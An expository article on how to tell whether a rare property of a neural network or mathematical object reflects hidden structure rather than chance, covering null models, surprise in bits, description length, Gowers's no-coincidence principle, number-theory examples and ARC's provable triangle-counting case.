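# How to judge whether a rare property of a learned function signals hidden structure rather than chance

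## What makes a property rare, and why rarity alone proves little

A learned function is a function whose parameters are set by a search or a training run rather than by hand. The most common kind today is the neural network, a stack of layers that each multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add numbers called biases, and pass the result through a simple curve. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well at some task. Reading these numbers usually reveals little about what the network will do, so people who want to understand such a function often start from something odd in its behaviour and then look inside it for an explanation.

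Suppose a network gives the same answer to a thousand varied yes-or-no questions. The cause may be structure, meaning a feature of the function's internal make-up that makes the property likely, although it looked unlikely beforehand. An output bias so large that nothing earlier in the network can outweigh it would count. The alternative is that the thousand answers agree by chance, and judging that requires some idea of how often a network would do this anyway.

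### Drawing a function at random

A null model is an explicit description of how an object would look if nothing special had produced it. A property is rare if the stated null model gives it a very low probability. A coin has a simple null model, in which tosses are independent and each lands heads half the time. A network has at least two natural null models, and they can give very different probabilities for the same property.

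One way to measure a property's rarity is to calculate its probability in a function drawn at random from the set of all functions. If an input is 20 bits long, there are about a million inputs, and a yes-or-no function is a list of about a million answers. Drawing one of these lists uniformly at random is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for every input. The probability that a thousand particular inputs all get the same answer is then 2^-999, because the first answer can be anything and the other 999 must match it.

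The other choice is to draw the weights at random. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, draw each weight and bias from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a smaller spread for the weights of wider networks. Engineers do something similar before training starts. Functions drawn this way are not equally likely, because some can be produced by far more settings of the weights than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that their probabilities differ by orders of magnitude and heavily favour simple functions. A function that gives the same answer to every input is among the simplest.

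*A computational no-coincidence principle* gives an extreme example of how much this can matter. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies formal explanations of neural network behaviour, but the example concerns random circuits of logic gates. Under some of the most natural ways of sampling these circuits, most sufficiently deep ones give the same output for every input, so a thousand identical outputs from one of them would be normal.

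A property is rare only relative to a null model, and a bad null model can do real damage. The statistician David Hand gives the example of Sally Clark, a British solicitor tried in 1999 for murdering her two children. The paediatrician Roy Meadow grossly underestimated the chance of two sudden natural deaths in one family by treating them as independent, although one makes the other more likely.

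### A hundred heads

A property can be extremely improbable under a sensible null model and still arise by chance. Every possible sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^-100, or roughly one in 10^30, yet one of them has to occur.

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober traces the temptation to reject a theory when something improbable happens to a rule of deductive logic that does not carry over to probabilities. The rule is that a theory is false if it implies that something will not happen and it does. If the theory implies only that the event *probably* will not happen, its occurrence does not show that the theory is probably false. For example, drawing the seven of hearts is a one-in-52 event, but it gives no reason to doubt the deck.

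An event's improbability under a theory is not, by itself, even weak evidence against the theory. Sober illustrates this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns, and the owner draws a white ball from it. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001%. A white ball was unlikely to come from the 2% urn, but it was 20,000 times less likely to come from the other, so the draw is strong evidence that the valet brought the 2% urn.

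A hundred heads in a row would make anyone suspicious, even though a fair coin produces that sequence with the same probability, 2^-100, as any other sequence of a hundred tosses. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) point out in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* that classical probability theory does not try to account for this suspicion. In *Randomness*, Vitányi finds the beginnings of an answer in two separate observations that Laplace made about such cases in the early nineteenth century.

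Laplace noticed that irregular sequences vastly outnumber those that follow an easily grasped rule. "All heads" is a short description, but most sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. Fewer than 2^80 strings of bits are under 80 bits long, so fewer than 2^80 of the 2^100 possible sequences of 100 coin tosses can have a description that short. A fair coin will produce such a sequence less than once in a million attempts on average.

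This helps in the many real cases where nobody named the pattern in advance. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, retells an example due to Leonid Levin. In 30 consecutive elections, the ruling party's share of the vote begins 0.99, and in every second election the next digit comes from the expansion of π. A citizen who had bet on this exact pattern beforehand could fairly have demanded odds of 10^15 to one, but no citizen would have thought of it. Gács credits Laplace with the reply that simple bets are so few that one could place all of them in advance and still make a large profit.

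Laplace also observed that letters on a table are as likely to spell CONSTANTINOPLE by chance as to fall in any other particular order. But a person who knows the word might well arrange them that way, while chance hardly ever would. Similarly, a two-headed coin makes a hundred heads certain, but no such cause comes to mind for a typical mix of heads and tails.

We can always invent an explanation that makes an outcome certain. For any jumble, we could imagine a machine built to print exactly that jumble. To see why this is cheating, we need a way to measure how contrived an explanation is.

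### Putting numbers on surprise

A p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If extremity is measured by the number of heads, 52 heads in 100 tosses has a p-value of about 0.38, because a fair coin gives 52 or more heads about 38% of the time. The exact sequence of tosses had probability 2^-100, but the p-value measures the probability of the property "at least 52 heads", which is common. Rafi and Greenland (2019) stress in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, so a small one may reflect a failed background assumption instead of a false hypothesis.

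They also recommend converting p-values into bits of surprise, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability. Ten heads in ten tosses has probability 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. The conventional threshold of 0.05 is 4.32 bits, only slightly more than four heads in a row. Each extra bit is equivalent to one more head in a row, which is easier to grasp than a string of zeros after a decimal point.

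A result's p-value and its surprise in bits both depend on what one chose to measure. A sequence of 100 tosses that alternates heads and tails has exactly 50 heads. If we measure only the number of heads, its p-value is 0.54, which is less than one bit of surprise, but nobody would believe the tosses were fair.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Ten heads in ten tosses is certain with a two-headed coin and has probability 1/1,024 with a fair one, so the ratio is 1,024. Sober understands evidence as this comparison, so an observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. The alternative need not be very precise. *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, averaging over every possible bias. A hundred heads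 in a hundred tosses then has probability 1/101 under the alternative, and the ratio is still about 2^93. A two-headed coin would give a ratio of 2^100, so not knowing the bias removes less than 7 of the 100 bits of evidence.

The same likelihood ratio seems to track what people mean by a coincidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 93 undergraduates to rate how coincidental sets of birthdays were. Four people are no less likely to all be born on October 4 by chance than to be born on four particular scattered dates. The students' ratings still followed the order of the likelihood ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

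Description length, the number of bits needed to state a property or an object in a language fixed beforehand, addresses the problem of a machine made to order to print the observed sequence. If two people agree in advance on a numbered list of 1,024 patterns, naming any pattern on the list takes 10 bits. "All heads" would surely be on the list, but a typical jumble of 100 coin flips would not, and specifying the machine that prints that jumble takes about 100 bits, as many as the jumble itself.

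Vitányi turns this into a comparison between chance, where coin tosses produce the n symbols directly, and cause, where coin tosses produce a program that a computer runs to print them. A program of L bits turns up with probability 2^-L, so cause is about 2^(n-L) times as probable as chance. If a 10-bit program prints a hundred heads, that factor is 2^90. For the made-to-order machine, L is about 100 and the advantage disappears. Laplace's two observations therefore have to be applied together, because an alternative that makes the outcome likely is evidence against chance only if it also has a short description.

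The natural limit of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. In Python, `print("H"*1000)` prints a thousand heads in 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits each, while a typical sequence of a thousand tosses needs a program of around 1,000 bits. Gács calls the bits of surprise minus the complexity the "deficiency of randomness", and it measures how strongly an outcome justifies suspicion of the null model. If the Python program stands in for the shortest one, the deficiency for a thousand heads is 1,000 − 120 = 880 bits.

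Kolmogorov complexity has two limitations. First, it depends on the programming language. Gács explains that changing the language shifts the complexity of every object by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long objects but can be large compared with the complexity of short ones. For example, the Python program that prints a hundred heads is 14 characters long, or 112 bits, while the sequence itself is only 100 bits. Second, no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. One can keep finding shorter programs without ever learning that the last one was the shortest. In practice, people use the description length in some stated language, which may miss regularities.

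Not everyone agrees that a long run of heads is surprising. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with 92 heads in a row, and Guildenstern reasons that this should surprise no one because each toss was as likely to be heads as tails. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* argues that he is right. In *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, Baras (2019) considers a similar case, ten fives in a row from a die that conclusive checks have already shown to be fair. Baras grants that anyone would be astonished, but argues that the astonishment would be no reason to believe in a hidden explanation, because the checks have ruled out the candidate explanations.

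Bits of surprise seem useful only while we are unsure whether the null model is true. For a trained network, we already know it is false, because training has moved the weights from where they started. So it is unclear what a tiny probability under that model adds.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether a property holds, whether it would hold by chance, and what makes it hold are separate questions. An arithmetical example from the philosopher Marc Lange, which Baras uses in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?*, shows how different they can be. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad in either direction, then typing them again in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The bottom row, for example, gives 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

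Does it hold? Sixteen divisions settle the matter.

One whole number in 37 is a multiple of 37. If our first null model is that the sixteen numbers are independent, the probability that all of them are multiples of 37 is 37^-16, or 83 bits of surprise. This overstates the surprise because the numbers come in pairs, and either both numbers in a pair are multiples of 37 or neither is. Dividing 1,000 by 37 leaves a remainder of 1, so 123321 leaves the same remainder as 123 + 321, and so does its partner 321123. There are therefore only eight trials, and the surprise drops to 42 bits.

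The pattern holds because the digits in every row, column and diagonal are evenly spaced. If we write them as a, a + d and a + 2d, the six-digit number equals 111,111a + 12,210d. Both 111,111 and 12,210 are multiples of 37, so the number is too. This fully explains the pattern, but neither the sixteen divisions nor the 42 bits gave any hint of it.

In one sense, an arithmetic fact has probability 1, because arithmetic could not have come out differently. Baras concludes that when people call such a fact improbable, they must be talking about what someone should have expected before working it out. A trained network's answers likewise follow from its fixed weights, so a thousand identical answers are improbable only under the null model. Baras adds that a fact can be fully expected and still lack an explanation. Someone who hears from a trustworthy friend that a coin always alternates between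 heads and tails will confidently predict the alternation without knowing why it happens.

Running the network on a thousand inputs establishes the property only for those inputs. How surprising the property is depends on the null model, and can range from 999 bits to almost none. Training explains how the weights came about, but not which feature of them produces the answers now. The cause could be the oversized output bias, a layer that outputs zeros for every input, or a thousand inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the output.

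The Alignment Research Center asks this kind of question about a much more ordinary property, that a trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network does. Its researchers want to know which structural features of the network cause this. A tiny probability under a good null model shows that chance explains the property poorly, but it does not show that there is a feature to find or that anyone could find it. Going further requires another premise, such as the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's claim that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

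## The digits of π and a number that is almost whole

The decimal digits of π look random. If they were, each digit would make up a tenth of them in the long run, each pair such as 37 a hundredth, each triple such as 137 a thousandth, and so on for longer blocks. Mathematicians call a number with this property normal. Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are so confident that π is normal in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* At the time, nobody had proved it or even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

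Counting the digits of π gives only limited evidence about whether they follow a pattern. By 2023 people had computed 62.8 trillion digits without seeing any sign of one. In a sample that large, chance alone shifts the share of 3s by about 0.000004 percentage points, so a count could not reveal that 3s make up 10.000001% of the digits instead of 10%. A finite count also cannot show how the digits beyond it behave.

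Gowers is confident because he also believes that a bias in π's digits would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. No bias has appeared there, so there is probably no reason for one, and therefore no bias. He admits that this is far from a proof, since he has not ruled out that π might "just happen" to contain only finitely many 7s.

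The belief that a bias would need a reason is an instance of the no-coincidence principle. Gowers writes that "if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." As an example, the Alignment Research Center supposes that 3s made up 11% of the first million digits of π, which would carry almost 800 bits of surprise under the random-digit model. Someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess to continue, while the no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might not apply to later digits. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct but the principle would be false.

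Gowers presents the principle as a generalisation from mathematical experience. He also suggests a stronger version, that on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find an explanation. He first heard something similar from the number theorist Don Zagier. Zagier's point was that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof of exactly what one would expect. One would expect the digits of π to be evenly spread, so there may be no particular reason for this, and no easy proof.

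The digits of π are as fixed as the calculator-keypad numbers, so a probability can only describe what we expect before we work them out. To show where such a probability can come from, Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so he gave this one a 7% chance of being prime before he checked and found that it was. The 7% describes the class of numbers one could pick in similarly arbitrary ways. In the same way, "π is almost certainly normal" means that a claim of hidden bias in its digits belongs to a class of claims that very rarely have a reason to be true.

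Some possibilities are surprising even though no natural null model assigns them a probability. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product seems hard. If P equalled NP, which means roughly that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, then our ability to multiply would, astonishingly, guarantee an ability to factorise. For such cases Gowers has a broader no-miracle principle, with the same wording except that "an apparent miracle" replaces "an apparently outrageous coincidence".

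### Why e^(π√163) is almost whole

Raising e to the power π√163 gives

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) misses a whole number by only 7.5 × 10^-13. Numbers built from e, π and square roots tend to have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under that null model, the chance of landing so close to a whole number, on either side, is 1.5 × 10^-12, or 39 bits of surprise. A search through many similar numbers would not account for it. Trying e^(π√n) for every n up to 1,000 means a thousand attempts, which lowers the surprise by 10 bits, to 29.

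The reason comes from the j-function, which belongs to the theory of elliptic curves. The philosopher Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, writes it as the series

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …

If q is −1/e^(π√163), the first term is −e^(π√163). Number theorists can show that for this q the whole series adds up to −640,320³. Rearranging gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

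The first two terms make 262,537,412,640,768,744. The third is about 7.5 × 10^-13, which is the observed shortfall, and the rest are far smaller.

The total comes out whole because 163 has an unusual property. If we extend the ordinary numbers by including √−163, the whole numbers of the larger system still factorise into primes in only one way, which is called having class number 1. No number above 163 has this property, but 43 and 67 do, so by the same argument e^(π√43) and e^(π√67) should also be close to whole numbers, though much less close. Their values are 884,736,743.99978 and 147,197,952,743.9999987.

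This example weakens Gowers's argument about π a little. Anyone who had calculated only twelve decimal places would have seen twelve 9s and could reasonably have concluded that the number was whole. So a reason can produce a pattern that lasts a long time and then stops. A bias in π would instead have to start after trillions of patternless digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

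He compares e^(π√163) with φ^100/√5, where φ is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. The second number also looks like an arbitrary irrational number, but it lies within 10^-21 of a whole number because the 100th Fibonacci number is exactly (φ^100 − φ^-100)/√5, and φ^-100 is tiny.

A reader who has seen the Fibonacci example can recognize (√2 + 1)^30 as a power of a root of a simple quadratic equation, rather than one more odd expression with a square root in it. Such powers may well have a reason to be nearly whole. This one is nearly whole because adding (1 − √2)^30, which is only about 3 × 10^-12, cancels all the square roots and leaves a whole number.

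What we know therefore affects which class we place a number in, and so how likely we think it is to have a given property. Someone who knew none of this theory would judge it extremely unlikely that e^(π√163) is almost whole, and Gowers calls that "a perfectly reasonable judgment, even though it happens to be mistaken". But after seeing the digits, the same person should conclude that there is probably a reason for them. Even if only one such expression in a million had a reason to be almost whole, a near miss this close would be over 600,000 times more likely to come from a reason than from chance.

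### What counts as a miracle

The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433, which nobody finds remarkable. Gowers would have been surprised by 000000, slightly less by 333333 or 123456, and less still by 345678 or 246810. Like Laplace, he links the difference to how easy the strings are to describe.

His rough definition of a miracle follows from this. Before doing a calculation, we have some probability distribution in mind for its outcome. A property of the outcome is a miracle if it is very unlikely under that distribution and has a very simple description. It stops being a miracle once somebody finds the reason for it.

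Gowers applies the definition to Goldbach's conjecture, unproved when he wrote, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Large even numbers usually have a great many such sums, and the count closely matches the prediction of a model that treats the primes as random, apart from obvious constraints such as only one prime being even. An enormous even number with no such sum would therefore be a miracle under the definition.

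But suppose the number of sums has four 5s among its last six digits. The probability of this is about one in 800, or nearly 10 bits, yet Gowers does not count it as a miracle because too many other descriptions are about as complex. The repeated digit could have been any of the ten, and the pattern could have appeared in the six digits before the last six. These alternatives alone raise the chance of some such pattern to about one in 40.

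Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π. A random string of 800 digits has about a 0.7% chance of containing six of the same digit in a row, which corresponds to about 7 bits of surprise. Gowers calls the run "genuinely surprising, but not surprising enough to demand an explanation".

One could define a simple description as a short computer program, as in Kolmogorov complexity. Gowers notes that this definition would often be too broad, because the patterns that amaze mathematicians tend to be simpler than it requires. A deeper difficulty is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green until some date, say the start of 2050, and blue from then on. Every green emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds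 to turn blue.

Gowers constructs a grue-like rival to Goldbach's conjecture: no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every case anyone has checked fits both conjectures. He separates them by asking what it would take for each to be false. It would take a miracle for Goldbach's conjecture to be false, and the tables of sums contain no hint of one. The rival is false if 2^1,000,000,000 behaves like any other large even number, so the same tables give it no support.

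That deals with one artificial conjecture but doesn't settle which descriptions are natural in general. Gowers proposes that a statement is more natural the less it depends on fixed constants. In his example, abc becomes abd, and the puzzle is what abbcccdddd should become. Replacing the third letter with a d gives abdcccdddd, but this seems ridiculous because the 3 and the d have no connection to the new string. The best answer is abbccceeeee. The string has one a, two b's, three c's and four d's, and moving the last group one step along turns four d's into five e's.

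Further knowledge can also change what seems natural. If we place points around a circle and join every pair with a straight line, then one, two, three, four and five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling looks like the only sensible rule until a short argument shows that the number of regions never exceeds the fourth power of the number of points, which doubling would eventually overtake. The natural candidate is then the only polynomial of degree at most four that fits the five values. It correctly predicts 31 regions for six points.

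Gowers admits that he has no definition of a miracle, or of a "nice formula", that is safe from Goodman's trick. He also gives no justification for the no-miracle principle, which he finds "rather mysterious". Without definitions, nobody can prove or refute the principle, but we can examine how well it works in difficult cases.

### Chebyshev's bias

Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the long run, the two kinds are equally common, but as we count upwards, the primes with remainder 3 are nearly always ahead. Up to 100 they lead by 13 to 11, and the primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed this pattern in 1853.

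The lopsidedness arises because the count that balances between the two remainders includes powers of primes as well as primes. In the formulas that describe how primes are distributed, the square of a prime has half the weight of a prime. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1, since (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1. The squares therefore make up part of the count for remainder 1, which leaves fewer primes with that remainder. On average, the primes with remainder 3 should lead by about half the number of primes up to the square root of the point we have reached.

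A proof also has to show that random-looking fluctuations do not outweigh this small lead. This requires the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which separate primes by their remainders, because the original hypothesis concerns all the primes together. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center still cited Chebyshev's bias as an example of a fact with a convincing reason but only a conditional proof.

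That has now partly changed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, that covers the generalised version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this by running the proof through independent proof checkers. The proof settles the bias in Chebyshev's own formulation, which gives each prime a weight that fades smoothly with size, but not how often remainder 3 leads. The standard calculation, from 1994, gives about 99.6% of the time on a logarithmic scale, but it also assumes that the zeros of the L-functions satisfy no unexpected linear relations, which Alpöge's theorems do not prove.

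The episode also shows that a reason can take far less space than a proof. The argument about squares takes a few sentences. The formal proof originally ran to about 17 million lines, and a shorter version posted five days later still has about 76,000.

### The bunkbed conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's example supports the idea that surprising facts have reasons. Gowers's argument about π also requires us to judge when a fact has no reason behind it, and mathematicians can get that judgment badly wrong.

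Take any network of points and links, make a second copy directly above it, and join some points to their copies with vertical posts, like a bunk bed. Then toss a fair coin for every link in the two copies and remove it if the coin lands tails, leaving the posts alone. In 1985 Kasteleyn conjectured that a point on the lower bunk is always at least as likely to stay connected to another point on the same bunk as to that point's copy on the upper one. After all, the upper copy seems further away. (The full conjecture allows biased coins too.)

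In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) call the claim "intuitively obvious". They had checked every connected network of up to eight points and trained a neural network to search for counterexamples with 20 or 30 points, but neither method found one.

Gladkov and colleagues eventually found a counterexample by reasoning. Hollom had already shown that a related conjecture fails for networks whose links join three points at a time. In one ten-point example, the chance of reaching the copy on the other bunk is 13/64, against 12/64 for the point on the same bunk. They replaced each of the six three-way links in this example with a piece of ordinary network that behaves nearly the same way. The resulting network has 7,222 points, and its two probabilities differ by less than 10^-4,331. In a smaller version with 82 points, the difference is around 10^-47, still far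 too small for random sampling to detect.

The bunkbed conjecture fails for a known reason, so its failure does not refute the no-coincidence principle. The mistake was to infer that no reason existed because we could not think of one. That inference was also riskier here than with Goldbach's conjecture. As even numbers grow, so does the number of ways to write them as a sum of two primes, which makes a counterexample less likely. In the bunkbed searches, the two probabilities moved closer together until they differed by less than 0.01, near the limit of what the sampling could detect. Confidence that no reason exists should depend on whether the evidence would have looked different if there were one.

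### Truths without short proofs

A more direct objection to the principle starts from Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short statements have only extremely long proofs. One example is a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the formal system F shorter than 10^100 symbols". If F proves only true statements, the sentence must be true, because a short proof would make it false. F can prove the sentence by checking every shorter candidate, but the proof would need at least 10^100 symbols.

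In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, a critic combined this with the fact that many mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before breaking, and argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if no striking pattern had only an astronomically long proof. ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Such an argument relies on default assumptions, such as independence, and further facts could overturn it. Mathematicians had a heuristic argument for Chebyshev's bias long before anyone could prove it. The self-referring sentence above also fits ARC's reply, because we can see in a couple of lines why the sentence is true, even though nobody could ever write out its proof.

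DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, thinks this way out creates a problem. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, the number of logical truths with no reasonably short proof grows exponentially with the length of the statement. The no-coincidence principle is therefore at best a useful rule of thumb if good reasons must be efficient proofs. Allowing other kinds of reasons makes it a dangerous guide for working mathematicians, who need intermediate results they can prove. DeDeo also suspects a selection effect, since people who trust the principle will avoid the parts of mathematics where it fails.

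The critic's other argument appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that we can find out what many simple systems will do no faster than by running them step by step. On this view, most truths are true "simply because they are true", and the tidy ones that mathematicians study are exceptions.

ARC accepts that many facts have no explanation, but only if they are not very surprising. If a thousand similar possibilities each have a 1% chance, around ten will come true, and those ten need no explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too improbable for the number of similar possibilities to account for it. The critic replied that any system of heuristic arguments will have blind spots, which will look like coincidences to anyone using it.

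These objections show that many truths lack short proofs, and perhaps short explanations of any kind. But a counterexample must also be outrageously improbable under a sensible null model, and the objections do not show that any of these truths is. ARC's reply has a weakness too, because a defender of the principle can always hope that someone will find a heuristic argument later. ARC says its confidence in explaining neural networks depends partly on this principle, and it has proposed a formal version so that people can at least ask whether it is true.

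### Are there accidents in mathematics?

Philosophers have also asked whether a mathematical truth can be an accident, and Baker argues that it can. He counts a true general statement as accidental if it has no proof or can be proved only by splitting it into many separate cases. His best candidate is the four-colour theorem. Four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ, and the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer to check 1,476 configurations one at a time. Baker thinks Goldbach's conjecture might be accidental too, if the only way to prove it is to cover all numbers above some bound with one argument and check the rest individually.

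Marc Lange also allows for coincidences in mathematics, but he counts facts as coincidental when no single explanation covers them all. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, illustrates Lange's view with the formula for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One proof treats even and odd n separately and arrives at n(n + 1)/2 both times, which could look like luck. Another proof writes the sum once forwards and once backwards, giving n pairs that each add up to n + 1, so the same argument covers both even and odd n. By contrast, the 13th digit of both π and e is 9 (counting the digit before the decimal point), and nothing seems to explain the two digits together.

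The mathematician Philip Davis took the opposite view. In a passage that Baker quotes, he wrote, "The existence of a coincidence implies the existence of an explanation." The best evidence for Davis involves 196,884, the same coefficient that determines how far e^(π√163) falls short of a whole number. John McKay noticed that it is also the sum of the two smallest dimensions associated with the Monster, a very large finite group of symmetries. Many mathematicians dismissed this as chance, but the other coefficients of the j-function turned out to match up with the Monster too. Richard Borcherds eventually found the connection, for which he won a Fields Medal in 1998. Baker still does not accept Davis's general claim. The only general support he sees for it is some version of Leibniz's principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and he asks what could justify that principle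 in mathematics.

Only an outrageous accident would refute Gowers's no-coincidence principle, and most of the proposed accidents are not very improbable. Two given digits of π, for example, have a one in ten chance of matching. The truth of Goldbach's conjecture would not be a surprising accident either, because the random model of the primes predicts it.

Zeilberger (2008), in *Opinion 90*, comes closer to offering one. He calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason an article of faith, and thinks that many beautiful results are true "Just Because". His main example is Ira Gessel's conjecture that a simple formula counts certain paths on a grid, although the formulas for similar paths are usually extremely complicated. Zeilberger and two colleagues had proved it with a long computer calculation that gave no hint of why the formula should be so simple. He offered $100 for a short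 proof without a computer, and hoped that nobody would find one. Alin Bostan, Irina Kurkova and Kilian Raschel have since published a human proof based on the theory of elliptic functions.

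## A graph with too many triangles: rarity that provably implies structure

Before settling on its formal version of the no-coincidence principle, the Alignment Research Center tried a simpler version about graphs, which it described in a comment under its 2025 post. Graphs are networks of points and links, like those in the bunkbed conjecture, and the coincidence here is an unusually large number of triangles. The principle is true in this setting.

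The graph has three groups of n points. Each possible link between points in different groups is present with probability p, independently of the rest, and there are no links within a group. A triangle is one point from each group with all three links between them. ARC takes p to be of order n^-0.5. For example, with n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, about a million of the 100 million possible links between any two groups are present, and each point has about 100 links to each of the other groups.

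### How many triangles to expect

There are n³ ways to choose one point from each group, and each choice forms a triangle with probability p³. The average number of triangles is therefore n³p³, which is n^1.5 if p is exactly n^-0.5. In the example it is a million.

If triangles appeared independently, the variance would be about n³p³ too. But two triangles that share a link need only five links between them instead of six, so they tend to occur together. Each triangle has 3(n − 1) possible partners of this kind, which gives

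variance = n³p³(1 − p³) + 3n³(n − 1)(p⁵ − p⁶).

The first part is about n^1.5 and the second about 3n^1.5. In the example they are roughly one million and three million, so the standard deviation is about 2,000.

ARC's threshold for an outrageous coincidence is of order n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number, which is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, even 2^(3n²) independent draws, one for every possible graph, would almost certainly not produce a count this high.

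With n = 10,000, this happens at about 42 million triangles, more than 20,000 standard deviations above the average. Under the bell curve, that count has about 305 million bits of surprise, but specifying the whole graph takes only 300 million yes-or-no choices.

### What ARC proved

ARC replaces "there is a reason" with something a computer can check. A verifier is a fast algorithm that receives the graph and an advice string, a short text that describes structure in the graph. ARC's proposition is that for every ε there is a verifier with two properties. If a large enough graph has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some advice string makes the verifier accept it. For a random graph, the probability that *any* advice string makes the verifier accept tends to zero as n grows.

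The length of the advice and the running time must both be at most proportional to the number of links. Without such a limit, the result would be trivial, because the verifier could ignore the advice and count the triangles. The obvious way to count them is to take every link between the first two groups and look for points in the third group linked to both ends. That takes about n² steps, but there are only about 3n^1.5 links.

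### Why it works

We can record the links between the first and second groups in an n-by-n table A, with a 1 for each link and a 0 for each missing one. Tables B and C do the same for the second and third groups and for the third and first. Three points, one from each group, form a triangle when their entries in A, B and C are all 1, so we can count the triangles by multiplying the three entries for each such choice of points and adding up the results.

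Now subtract p from every entry, and call the resulting tables A′, B′ and C′. Substituting A = p + A′ and so on, then multiplying out, splits the number of triangles into eight terms:

- One term is the average, n³p³.
- Three terms contain a single primed table. They depend only on how many links each pair of groups has. A surplus of D links adds np²D triangles.
- Three terms contain two primed tables. They depend only on how many links each point has. For every point in a group, we multiply its surplus of links to one of the other groups by its surplus to the other. We then add up the results and multiply by p.
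- The last term contains A′, B′ and C′ together.

The verifier first checks for unusual numbers of links, which it can do without advice. In the example, it could accept any graph where the number of links between two of the groups differs from a million by more than 1%, or where some point has more than 200 links to another group. A random graph almost never has either feature.

If a graph has neither, the first seven terms add up to at most just over 4 million triangles. That total includes the average, at most 30,000 triangles from the link totals, and at most a million per group from the terms with two primed tables, because each point's surplus lies between −100 and 100. If such a graph has 42 million triangles, the other 38 million must come from the last term.

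To bound that term, think of a table as something that turns one list of n numbers, or vector, into another. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a table stretches a vector if the result is longer than the original. Suppose A′ never multiplies a vector's length by more than s. Then it can't stretch any column of B′ by more than s, so the product A′B′ is at most s times the size of B′, if we measure the size of a table in the same way as the length of a vector. The last term multiplies the entries of A′B′ by the matching entries of C′ and adds them up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most

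s × (size of B′) × (size of C′).

Each of these tables has about n²p entries close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so its size is about √(n²p), or n^0.75, which is 1,000 in the example. Reaching 38 million requires s to be about 38.

Random graphs do not come close to this. *Spectral radii of sparse random matrices* (Benaych-Georges, Bordenave and Knowles, 2017) bounds the stretch for random graphs in which different pairs of points can have different link probabilities, including graphs with groups. For large n, the stretch here is at most about 2√(np), or 2n^0.25, which would be 20 in the example. The last term in a random graph is therefore at most of order n^0.25 × n^0.75 × n^0.75 = n^1.75. If a graph has n^(1.75+ε) triangles and ordinary numbers of links, its table must stretch some vector about n^ε times further than a random graph's table would.

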